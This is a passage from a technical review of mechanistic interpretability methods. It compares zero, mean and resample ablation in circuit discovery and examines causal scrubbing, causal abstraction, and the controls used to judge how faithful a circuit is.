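The full model's performance fell as the right name appeared more often, but the circuit's barely did. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit's description places the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads at the second "John", so the experimenter keeps their outputs there and ablates them at the second "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads then receive the signal that "John" is a repeat without the matching signal for "Mary", and they steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly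 to "John" in the ablated model.

Nainani and colleagues did not find this effect on the original prompts, where only one name is repeated, so it doesn't explain the published 87%. But a researcher who checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer on the new prompts would have concluded that it generalised almost perfectly, even though its performance there was partly due to which positions she chose to ablate.

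### A model whose mechanism is known

In a trained model, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement between ablations comes from the tests or from a mistake about the mechanism. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, computes the share of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

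The model has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer's head and the second layer's MLP block do nothing, so the only parts that matter are the input, the first MLP block, the second layer's head and the output. The ablation methods disagree about the edge from the input to the second layer's head. The input encodes each character and its position, but the head uses only the position information from this edge.

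The third position has the same position code whatever character is there. Resampling from another input therefore restores the code the head uses, and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation deletes the code, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Mean ablation agrees with resampling if the researcher computes a separate mean for each position. Averaging over all positions destroys the position code, so it should give the same result as zero ablation.

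A good search algorithm can look bad if it uses one type of ablation and the correct circuit is defined by another. In their 2023 work on ACDC, Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on X-Proportion, a compiled model. They defined the correct circuit as the one needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the one needed under resample ablation. They also adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges, as ACDC already did. With these changes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, both on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model that reverses its input.

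X-Proportion has two correct circuits even though its mechanism is fully known. A disagreement between ablations therefore does not by itself show that a researcher has misunderstood the mechanism.

### Copying circuits in five Pythia models

The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted show how large these disagreements can become in trained models. In their task, the model reads six words, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and must produce the sixth. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, extracting three circuits per model for each of four word-frequency bands and for a mixture. ACDC resampled from a corrupted prompt that replaced only the repeated five words.

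Bayat Makou and colleagues defined two cores of edges that the circuits shared. The majority core contains edges found in at least three of the five conditions. Under resampling, it recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The strict core contains only edges found in all five conditions. It did much worse under resampling, recovering 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

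Under mean ablation, the strict core's accuracy fell to 28% to 32% in the two smallest models and to at most 0.5% in the three with 410 million parameters or more. In the 410-million-parameter model, it fell from 51% to at most 0.5%. The 99% figure is not comparable because it concerns a different set of edges.

The full circuits lost accuracy as well. Across the five models, they scored 42% to 96% under resampling and 14% to 68% under mean ablation. In the three larger models, zero ablation set more than 90% of the edges to zero and left the circuits with at most 0.5% accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to activations unlike any the models normally produce.

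Mean ablation was harsher than resampling here but gentler for the IOI circuit. The corrupted prompts probably explain much of the difference. The first 16 words are identical in the clean and corrupted prompts, and a transformer's activations at one position don't depend on later positions, so resampling activations at those 16 positions changes nothing. Edges outside the circuit can still carry the original words, including the answer. Mean ablation removes that information because it averages over prompts with different words. For IOI, Miller and colleagues resampled from prompts with unrelated names, which replaced the original names with others.

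*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the same problem in models whose weights are mostly zero. In one task, the model must copy a variable name to the end of a piece of code. Each clean prompt and its corrupted partner contain the same variable name, so patching between them does not test the part of the circuit that copies the name. The researchers got good scores much more easily with patching, but considered the resulting circuits unsatisfying and used mean ablation instead.

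The outcome can also differ between models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, uses matched corrupted prompts for all its circuits. With mean ablation instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges, and those that survived a change of ablation generally kept most of the graph. This is expected because the replacement values matter more when they make up more of the computation.

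#### Keeping more edges than the circuit contains

Bayat Makou and colleagues found gaps of similar size without changing the replacement value. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The table compares the two for the strict core under resampling.

| Model | Full circuit, edge-level | Strict core, edge-level | Strict core, source-level |
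| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia 160M | 92% | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 96% | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia 1B | 93% | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88% | 12% | 97% |

The two ways of scoring the strict core differ by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, a set of edges that fails most of the time at edge level scores almost perfectly at source level. Similarly, under zero ablation, source-level accuracy in the three larger models was 35% to 90%, compared with at most 0.5% at edge level. Source-level scoring is a weak test of a claim about edges because a circuit can pass it with the right components but the wrong connections.

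#### Whether a small effect comes from the ablation

The study's main conclusion is that frequent and rare words don't need different circuits for copying. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took edges that the search had found for only one type of prompt, added them to the strict core, and measured the gain in accuracy. Under resampling, the average gain on other types was 81% to 97% of the gain on the type the edges came from. The gain on the original type was larger by only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant in all five models.

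The advantage was at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and not statistically significant under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably produced it. But zero ablation leaves the three larger models with almost no accuracy, so there is little to compare. In those models, the advantage under mean ablation was 4.8 to 6.9 points, two to four times as large as under resampling. It was not significant because the results varied more under mean ablation.

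They were more careful in a replication on subject–verb agreement. The 410-million-parameter model showed a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and a nonsignificant 0.2 points under zero ablation, but a direct comparison of the ablations found no reliable difference. They explain that significance under only one intervention doesn't show that the two disagree. The same caution applies to their copying results.

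### A preregistered grid of 15,840 specifications

The studies so far changed a few choices at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven in combination to test whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach compatible conclusions. The motive was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and a circuit could form part of that documentation.

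Mahale searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits, varying the search objective, the ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The plan, registered before the main run, contained 18,480 combinations. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then classified each circuit by where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

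Two specifications gave different statements about the circuit 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%. The most common statement (41%) was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers, followed by the statement that it is sparse and mainly in late layers (28%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges, but two random circuits of typical size would share about 0.3%.

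The effect of the choice of ablation on circuit size depended largely on which corrupted prompts supplied the replacement values. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction between the two accounted for 78.8% of the variance in size, and the choice of ablation alone for 4.4%. This fits the copying results, where resampling was lenient because the corrupted prompts shared so much with the clean ones.

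With the ablation fixed, 70.1% of pairs of statements still differed. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement the most, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Each figure comes from fixing only one choice, so we can't tell from them how often statements would differ if analysts agreed on both the ablation and the prompts.

Much of the disagreement reflects circuit size. A third of the accepted circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so they lead to different statements about whether the mechanism is sparse. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs differed. The acceptance rule contributed to this mix of sizes because it kept 99.7% of specifications that used comprehensiveness as the metric and 22% of those that used sufficiency. The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, no better than guessing between two names. Few researchers would publish one as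 an explanation of IOI, so the 73.2% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree.

At equal size, the discovered circuits were also more stable than random ones, whose statements differed in 42.3% of pairs. Mahale therefore doesn't claim that circuit discovery is no better than chance. But the advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 edges, and between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits' statements agreed more often than those of the discovered circuits. A random set of that many edges touches nearly every component, so it almost always leads to the same uninformative statement.

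#### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation, which would make differences like those Mahale found matter less. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

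This kind of comparison doesn't settle the matter in either study. For Mahale's smallest circuits, chance agreement is unsurprising, because they can't do the task. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts, they will agree on about 90% even if their errors are unrelated, and a low kappa then shows only that they fail on different prompts. The same arithmetic weakens the corresponding evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the larger models, because two circuits with 92% accuracy would agree on about 85% by chance. The studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but kept one search method and one ablation, while Mahale changed the methods.

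Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and leaves open whether the result holds for larger models. A replication on Pythia 160M was preregistered but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, provide some evidence from a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. They varied several settings at once, including the type of intervention, and also obtained many different circuits. No method gave consistently less scattered results than the others.

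### Different questions or weak tests

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has also specified the ablation and the metric. On this view, the results of different ablations don't conflict, because each ablation tests something different. A circuit that fails under zero ablation but passes under resample ablation with matched prompts can't produce the behaviour on its own, but it does carry the information that differs within each pair.

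An author who accepts this view has to decide what counts as part of the task, choose a matching ablation, describe the procedure precisely, and limit the claim accordingly. *Circuit Condensation* limits its claim by comparing circuit sizes under one ablation throughout and noting that its edge counts do not imply that the circuits would work with all other activity set to zero.

X-Proportion is a strong argument for this view, but not every disagreement fits it. A mean over seven prompts and a mean over a hundred are estimates of the same thing, so choosing between them doesn't change the question being asked about GPT-2. An author can also use this view to excuse any failure. If a circuit passes under mean ablation but fails under resampling, the author can say the question was about mean ablation. That reply is convincing only if the author chose the question before seeing the results.

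On the opposing view, a claim that holds under only one ablation method has not been well tested. In Mayo's terms, the test is not severe if a wrong circuit could have passed because the replacement values supplied what it lacked. The prompts with two repeated names show that this can happen. Two ablations with different side effects are less likely to both help a wrong circuit pass, so passing both is stronger evidence than passing either one.

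On this view, an author should run several ablations and report all of them, including the failures. Some recent studies do this. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacement values. With all four, their method ranked a backup head above another head 94% to 97% of the time. Ranking heads by ablating each one in the normal model did so 60% of the time with zeros and 75% with means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether circuits are specific to their tasks. It reran its main experiments under mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for an activation.

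*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a result that didn't depend on the type of ablation. The researchers gave a model examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and it learned to continue the pattern. When they ablated certain heads, the model returned to ordinary addition on every problem, whether they used zeros, means or replacements chosen for each prompt. The zero ablation is the most informative because the means came from ordinary addition problems and might themselves have pushed the model towards ordinary answers. There is no particular reason to expect zeros to do the same.

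Authors can also report how much the circuit depends on the method. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and routinely publishing measures of stability. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes reporting how often the search selects each edge across a range of settings, which separates a stable core from edges that appear only under some settings. As the paper acknowledges, these frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes. If every setting uses the same lenient corrupted prompts, an edge the model depends on may be missing from all the circuits.

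A circuit should not have to pass under every ablation. The correct resampling circuit for X-Proportion failed under zero ablation, as did nearly every copying circuit in the larger Pythia models. When almost all circuits fail a test, whether they are right or wrong, failing it is weak evidence against any one of them.

A more useful requirement is that authors can explain a disagreement and test their explanation. The cases above suggest several explanations and ways to check them.

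| Passes under | Fails under | Possible explanation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ablation | Zero ablation | The circuit needs a constant from outside | Put back the means for a few components at a time and see which ones restore the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | Resampling | The replacement activations favour a particular wrong answer | Resample from prompts with other answers, and record the logits of the right and wrong answers separately |
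| Resampling from matched prompts | Mean ablation | Edges outside the circuit carry information that both prompts share | Resample from prompts in which that information differs too |
| Source-level scoring | Edge-level scoring | The components use connections that the circuit leaves out | Restore the missing edges in groups |

An author who expects the ablation methods to disagree can predict how. Someone proposing the smaller X-Proportion circuit, for example, could state in advance that it will fail under zero ablation and that restoring the position code alone will repair it. If the repair didn't work, the circuit would be missing something besides the position code, and passing under resample ablation would no longer be enough to support the account of how the model works.

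## Testing what each component is said to compute with causal scrubbing

Scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality depend on which heads are in a circuit, not on what each head is said to compute, so they can't test claims about computation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

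Causal scrubbing uses the description of what each component computes to decide which activations to overwrite. Suppose a head's only job is to signal that a name appears twice. Its output on one sentence with a repeated name should then work just as well in a run on another such sentence. The researcher makes all the swaps her hypothesis permits in the same run and checks whether the model still behaves the same way.

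### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is the network, drawn as a graph. The second is a simpler graph, the interpretation, in which each node computes a feature of the prompt that a person can understand. The third is a matching, which assigns each node of the interpretation to a part of the network. The researcher claims that any unmatched part of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour.

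The matching implies only that prompts with the same value of the feature produce interchangeable activations. It doesn't specify which activation stands for which value. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that interchangeability is weaker than the full claim, and that testing it can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

Next, the researcher unfolds the network into a tree. As in path patching, each route from the input to the output gets its own copy of the input, so she can use a different prompt for each route. If she uses the same prompt for all of them, the tree computes exactly what the network does.

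She then chooses the prompts, working backwards from the output:

1. She draws a reference prompt at random and notes its correct answer.
2. For each matched component that feeds into the output, she draws a random prompt that has the same value of the hypothesised feature as the reference prompt.
3. That prompt becomes the reference for the component's own inputs. She repeats the second step for them, and continues until she reaches the start of the network.
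4. For the unmatched inputs to a component, she draws any prompt at random. All the unmatched inputs to one component share the same random prompt, because otherwise the result would depend on how finely she had divided the network.
5. She runs the tree on this mixture of prompts and compares its output with the correct answer to the original reference prompt.

She repeats this many times and averages the loss. The usual score is

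loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_model is the network's normal loss and L_random is its loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the prompts. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Chan and colleagues warn that it has little meaning as a fraction and mainly helps in comparing hypotheses.

### A worked example

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 1 to 4 and outputs "yes" if at least one of them is above 2. Component A outputs 1 if the first number is above 2 and 0 otherwise. Component B does the same for the second number. The last step outputs "yes" if A or B outputs 1. It does not use the output of a third component, C.

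A researcher has worked all this out correctly and wants to test it. Her reference prompt is (4, 1), and the right answer is "yes".

- For A, she needs another prompt whose first number is above 2. She draws (3, 2), and A outputs 1.
- For B, she needs a prompt whose second number is not above 2. She draws (1, 2), and B outputs 0.
- For C, any prompt will do, so she draws (2, 4).

The last step receives 1 and 0 and correctly outputs "yes". If she had wrongly believed that A detects even numbers, she could have replaced the 4 with a 2. A would then have output 0, and the answer would have been "no".

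The table gives the results for six claims about A, averaged over all 16 prompts and all permitted swaps. The claims about B and C are correct in all six cases. The loss is the share of wrong answers. It is 0% for the network and 37.5% when the answers are shuffled.

| Claim about what A's output represents | First numbers the researcher may swap | Wrong answers | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
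| Whether the number is above 2 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Whether the number is 2 or less | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0% | 100% |
| The exact number | None | 0% | 100% |
| Whether the number is above 1 | 2, 3 and 4 with each other | 16.7% | 56% |
| Whether the number is even | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 25% | 33% |
| Nothing relevant | Any | 25% | 33% |

The claim about even numbers scores 33%, but it is no more accurate than the claim that A is irrelevant. The 33% comes from the researcher's correct description of B. The score for a claim about one component therefore means little until she compares it with the score for treating that component as irrelevant.

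The claim about the exact number is false, because A outputs the same value for 3 and 4. It still scores 100% because it permits no swaps that could expose the error. In general, the more information a researcher attributes to a component, the fewer swaps she can make and the easier the test is to pass. The hypothesis that everything in the network might matter rules nothing out, so it permits no swaps and always passes.

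### The bracket classifier

Redwood Research first applied the method to a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. For example, (())() is balanced and )( is not. The model classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the totals and that head 2.1 checks the running count. They also hypothesized that head 0.0 computes the share of opening brackets, which heads 1.0 and 2.0 then use, and that head 2.1 combines a separate check from each position.

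| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 and 2.0 check the totals, and 2.1 checks the running count | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
| Second row, plus the source of the information for 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Second row, plus the source of the information for 2.1 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

A slightly wrong description can easily score well, as the first two rows show. The researchers noted that they wouldn't have known from the 88% alone that the check on the first bracket was missing. The two descriptions agree on most strings, so the swaps rarely expose the difference. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

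For the third row, the researchers also replaced head 0.0's output on those routes with its output on a random string, which recovered 84%. The claim about what head 0.0 computes therefore does only four percentage points better than treating the head as irrelevant, and most of the 88% does not depend on head 0.0.

The full hypothesis scored 72%, which is lower than a constant guess would score. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed model. On the table's scale, that program would score 87%. Its score is so high because the zero point of the scale is the loss after shuffling the answers. The model is extremely confident, so that loss is 4.30, far worse than the loss from ordinary guessing.

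One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment on the published results and apologised for omitting the comparison. The researcher still considered the explanation meaningful, because the model is very confident, and expected that recalibrating the scrubbed model's probabilities would make it do much better than the constant guess. That is plausible, but it was only a prediction.

### Induction in a small language model

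The second application tested the standard account of induction heads, in which queries and values come directly from the tokens and keys come from a previous-token head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model without MLP blocks. The researchers selected web text passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on a different passage than the rest of the model raised the loss to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score measures how much of this 0.053 gap it recovers. The researchers tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together.

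| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of every first-layer head to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads untouched for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
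| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first row is a good example of a severe test. Researchers widely accepted the standard account, but it missed about two-thirds of the effect, mostly because the queries used more than the current token. Testing each part alone would have made the account look much better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later reported 28% for a similar account, but on a stricter scale.

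The fourth hypothesis scored highest, but the researchers preferred the fifth because it makes more specific claims. Three of the first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Because each copy has the same embedding, attending to all of them produces nearly the same output as attending to the current one. The fifth hypothesis includes this explanation, which lowers its score by five percentage points.

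These experiments test computation less completely than the ones on brackets. Each interpretation was the network with some connections removed, so the scores show which routes carry the information the induction heads need. The experiments test a description of what a head does with that information only where the researchers built one into how they rewrote the network, as they did with the three heads in the last row.

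Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later used the method to test it. He separated the heads' queries, keys, values and positions as in the published diagram, and left the MLP blocks running on every route. He gave everything outside the circuit a sentence with the same template but different names. In a later review of *Causal scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, called Redwood's results on IOI mediocre. The circuit's 87% recovery under mean ablation was thus compatible with a much weaker result on a test that also checked its connections.

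### False hypotheses that pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested which errors the method catches by applying it to small computations they had written themselves. One program added four digits in a particular order, and they tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose as a hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong. So the method can detect a wrong account of the steps even when that account gives the right final answer.

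Causal scrubbing can test which algorithm a network uses only if the interpretation includes the algorithm's steps. If a researcher represents an entire sorting procedure as one node, she can't discover whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort, because both produce the same sorted list. Scheurer and colleagues found this easy to forget when one algorithm seemed the obvious way to compute something. The researcher can instead divide the node into the steps that one of the algorithms would take, so that the test can fail if the network doesn't follow them.

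Errors can also cancel out. In one of their examples, the input is two random bits and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher claims that it returns the second bit. Under her hypothesis, she can replace the first bit with anything. Doing so corrects some of the model's errors and introduces new ones, so the average loss stays at 0.5 and her false hypothesis appears to explain the model perfectly.

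The first model does no better than chance, but a second example shows the same problem in a model that does better. The task is to add a list of digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1. The model computes this sum but always adds an extra 2, so its average error is 2. A researcher claims that the model ignores the final number.

| Final number | Replacement | Error after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
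| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. With shuffled answers the error is 6. Looking at each prompt separately would reveal the problem, because half of the errors change. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend checking individual losses and being cautious about models that do badly on the task, since cancellation is only possible when the model makes errors that a swap can correct.

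Scrubbing under a false hypothesis can even improve the model's performance. The Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely, so a researcher who wrongly treats such heads as irrelevant will overestimate how well the rest of her circuit performs. If she has also missed a component that helps, the two mistakes can offset each other. The Redwood researchers listed this limitation when they introduced causal scrubbing.

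The researchers met a related problem in the bracket experiments. One version of the claim about head 2.1 scored 77%. They then made the claim more specific by dividing the head's input into parts and drawing each part from a different string. The score rose to 84%, though it should have fallen or at best stayed the same. Some strings that passed the hypothesised check still carried a signal that they were unbalanced, and mixing parts from several strings diluted that signal. The researchers did not accept the higher score as legitimate.

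An invented game makes the danger clearer. A model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. On easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. On hard rounds it would gain 10 or lose 20, so it says "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average score over both kinds of round is 0.25. A researcher falsely claims that it outputs the correct answer on hard rounds. When she scrubs a hard round, she can replace the model's output with its output from any round where, according to her claim, it would give the hard round's correct answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which it happened to guess that answer. Because the false claim lets her substitute these guesses for "I don't know", the scrubbed model gains an average of 5 points on hard rounds, and its overall average rises to about 2.6.

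Most researchers would be suspicious of a score this far above the original. But a smaller gain of the same kind could offset a real omission elsewhere, and the total would look normal.

### Searching for the worst permitted swap

The Redwood researchers proposed to deal with these cases by adding an adversary, a second person who adds whatever details to the hypothesis change the score the most. In the bracket experiment, the adversary would require all the parts of head 2.1's input at one position to come from the same string. The original hypothesis permits this, so its author can't object, and the score returns to 77%.

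A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested using the worst swap that the hypothesis permits. In the example with two bits, always setting the first bit so that the model is wrong raises the loss from 0.5 to 1. In the addition example, always choosing +1 as the replacement raises the average error from 2 to 3. Both false hypotheses then fail the test. The worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, though, because a single bad swap can determine the result.

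Chan and colleagues had not solved one problem with the full adversarial version. Causal scrubbing lets researchers replace the network's graph with any other graph that computes the same function. They need this to express many ordinary hypotheses, such as the claim that a particular direction in an activation carries the relevant information. But the adversary may need a different rewriting from the one the original author used, and there may be no way to combine the two. Chan and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

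### Whether the test is too strict

When Redwood published the method, one reader worried that it was too strict a standard for what counts as a genuine circuit. One of the method's developers replied, in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, that the swaps follow from what the researcher has claimed. They shouldn't affect the average output if the hypothesis is true, so a researcher can't attribute a hypothesis's failure to an overly strict test.

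This is right about exact hypotheses, but researchers don't expect a description of a trained network to be exact. Small inaccuracies can add up when the researcher makes many swaps at once. The full bracket hypothesis used up to 51 different strings in one run, 42 of them for head 2.1. That head classifies a string as unbalanced if it detects a problem at any position. Suppose that each of 40 positions has an independent 2% chance of producing a false alarm. The head would then reject 55% of balanced strings, even though the description is right 98% of the time at each position. The low score would correctly show that the description can't replace the head, but it would make the description seem much less accurate than it is.

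The Redwood researchers recognised that they were inconsistent in permitting a swap only if the two prompts have exactly the same value of the feature, while in practice accepting hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance. Requiring exact equality also makes it hard to test claims about continuous quantities, where similar values should be nearly interchangeable. And if no other prompt in the data shares the feature's value, the test can't be run properly. This can happen in ordinary web text, where there may be only one passage with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname after each.

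It was also unclear what counted as a good score. A few months after publication, a co-author wrote in the discussion of *Causal scrubbing* that he most regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. Explanations with lower scores were only partly correct, and he couldn't say whether the missing part was minor or made them useless. He suggested judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

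A more practical objection is that causal scrubbing can require too much computation. The algorithm visits a component once for every route through the interpretation, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the interpretation's size. Testing a sparse hypothesis about a few heads is feasible, but testing a dense one, with connections between most of its parts, may not be.

In a later review, Shlegeris says few people adopted the method because it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field wasn't very focused on checking whether explanations were faithful. He thinks the low scores it gives explanations are accurate. The negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability work a few months later, and he concluded that very faithful explanations of realistic models were probably unattainable. In reply, another researcher pointed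 to successes on small models. An account of how a toy network does modular arithmetic had held up well, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles.

A low score is good evidence against a hypothesis as stated, provided the network still behaves sensibly when it receives activations from many prompts at once. Vague hypotheses, correlated features and errors that cancel out can all produce a high score, so a high score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis. The method is therefore most useful for comparing specific hypotheses about the same network, as in the induction study, where each failure suggested what to add next.

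### Predicting a change instead of no change

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a closely related approach, causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. She then tests the match with interchange interventions. She runs the network on a base prompt, but sets one part to the value it takes on a second prompt, the source. She makes the equivalent change in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

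For the network that checks for a number above 2, the base prompt could be (1, 1), for which the answer is "no", and the source prompt could be (4, 2). In the algorithm, the researcher changes the variable "the first number is above 2" from false to true, so the predicted answer becomes "yes". In the network, she replaces A's output of 0 with 1, its output on the source prompt, and the network's answer should also become "yes". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm agree.

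The S-Inhibition Head experiment in the IOI study followed the same logic. Wang and colleagues reversed the signals they thought the heads carried, and the model's preference reversed too. Predicting a specific change in the answer is often riskier than predicting no change, because many wrong hypotheses also predict no change.

As commenters on *Causal scrubbing* discussed, causal scrubbing compares the network's performance before and after the swaps and never uses the interpretation's output, while interchange interventions compare the network with the algorithm directly. Interchange interventions would therefore expose both of the cancelling errors above. The model that returns the first bit is claimed to return the second, and those bits differ on half of all inputs, so the comparison would expose this error even without an intervention.

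Causal scrubbing has the advantage of unfolding the network into a tree, so a researcher can give one component different inputs on different routes. It also makes all its swaps together, whereas early versions of causal abstraction changed one variable at a time. Geiger's group later brought the methods closer by allowing several interventions at once. The commenter who had compared the two methods in most detail knew of hypotheses on which they disagree, but was unsure how common these are.

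Neither method solves the vagueness problem. A researcher who matches A to a variable that stores the exact first number gets perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, because the rest of her algorithm can check whether the stored number is above 2.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A variable in an algorithm may not correspond to a whole head or neuron, so researchers often use an alignment map, a function that transforms a network's activations so that separate parts represent separate variables. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation vector so that a few of the new directions represent the variable. This method performed best on the track for locating variables in the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

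Learning the map makes the test easier to pass, because the researcher searches for a match instead of testing one she specified beforehand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a map with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

In a simplified version of the argument, the activations at some layer are different for every prompt. They therefore identify the prompt, which determines the value of any variable that the algorithm computes from it. A flexible enough map can extract that value, whether or not the network ever uses it. After an intervention, the map must convert the changed variables back into activations. If each possible answer has some activations from which the later layers produce it, the map can output the ones that produce the answer the algorithm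 predicts, and the map is then doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also found maps with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on IOI for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. When maps are this flexible, a perfect score doesn't support a hypothesis about what the network computes, because a false hypothesis would get one too.

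Most studies restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations. The proof concerns maps without that restriction, so it doesn't show that every use of causal abstraction is uninformative. But the restriction needs a justification, and researchers usually justify it by assuming that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how models encode information. If researchers drop linearity, they have no principled way to decide how complex the map can be.

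One response is to require the map to work beyond the data used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that what a system computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A map that has only memorised which activation gives which answer should fail on new names and new sentence templates. This makes the test harder to pass, but a flexible map could also learn the task itself and so generalise. A researcher can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it does equally well on new prompts there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

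## Comparing a circuit with random circuits and other controls

A control is a comparison case that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found, such as a network with random weights. If the control scores as well as the real case, the score is not evidence for the claim. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether the IOI circuit's faithfulness score is significant without such a comparison. Researchers have since tried several kinds of control, which detect different errors.

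| Control | Error it could expose |
| --- | --- |
| Random circuits in the same model | Almost any subgraph of that size would score as well |
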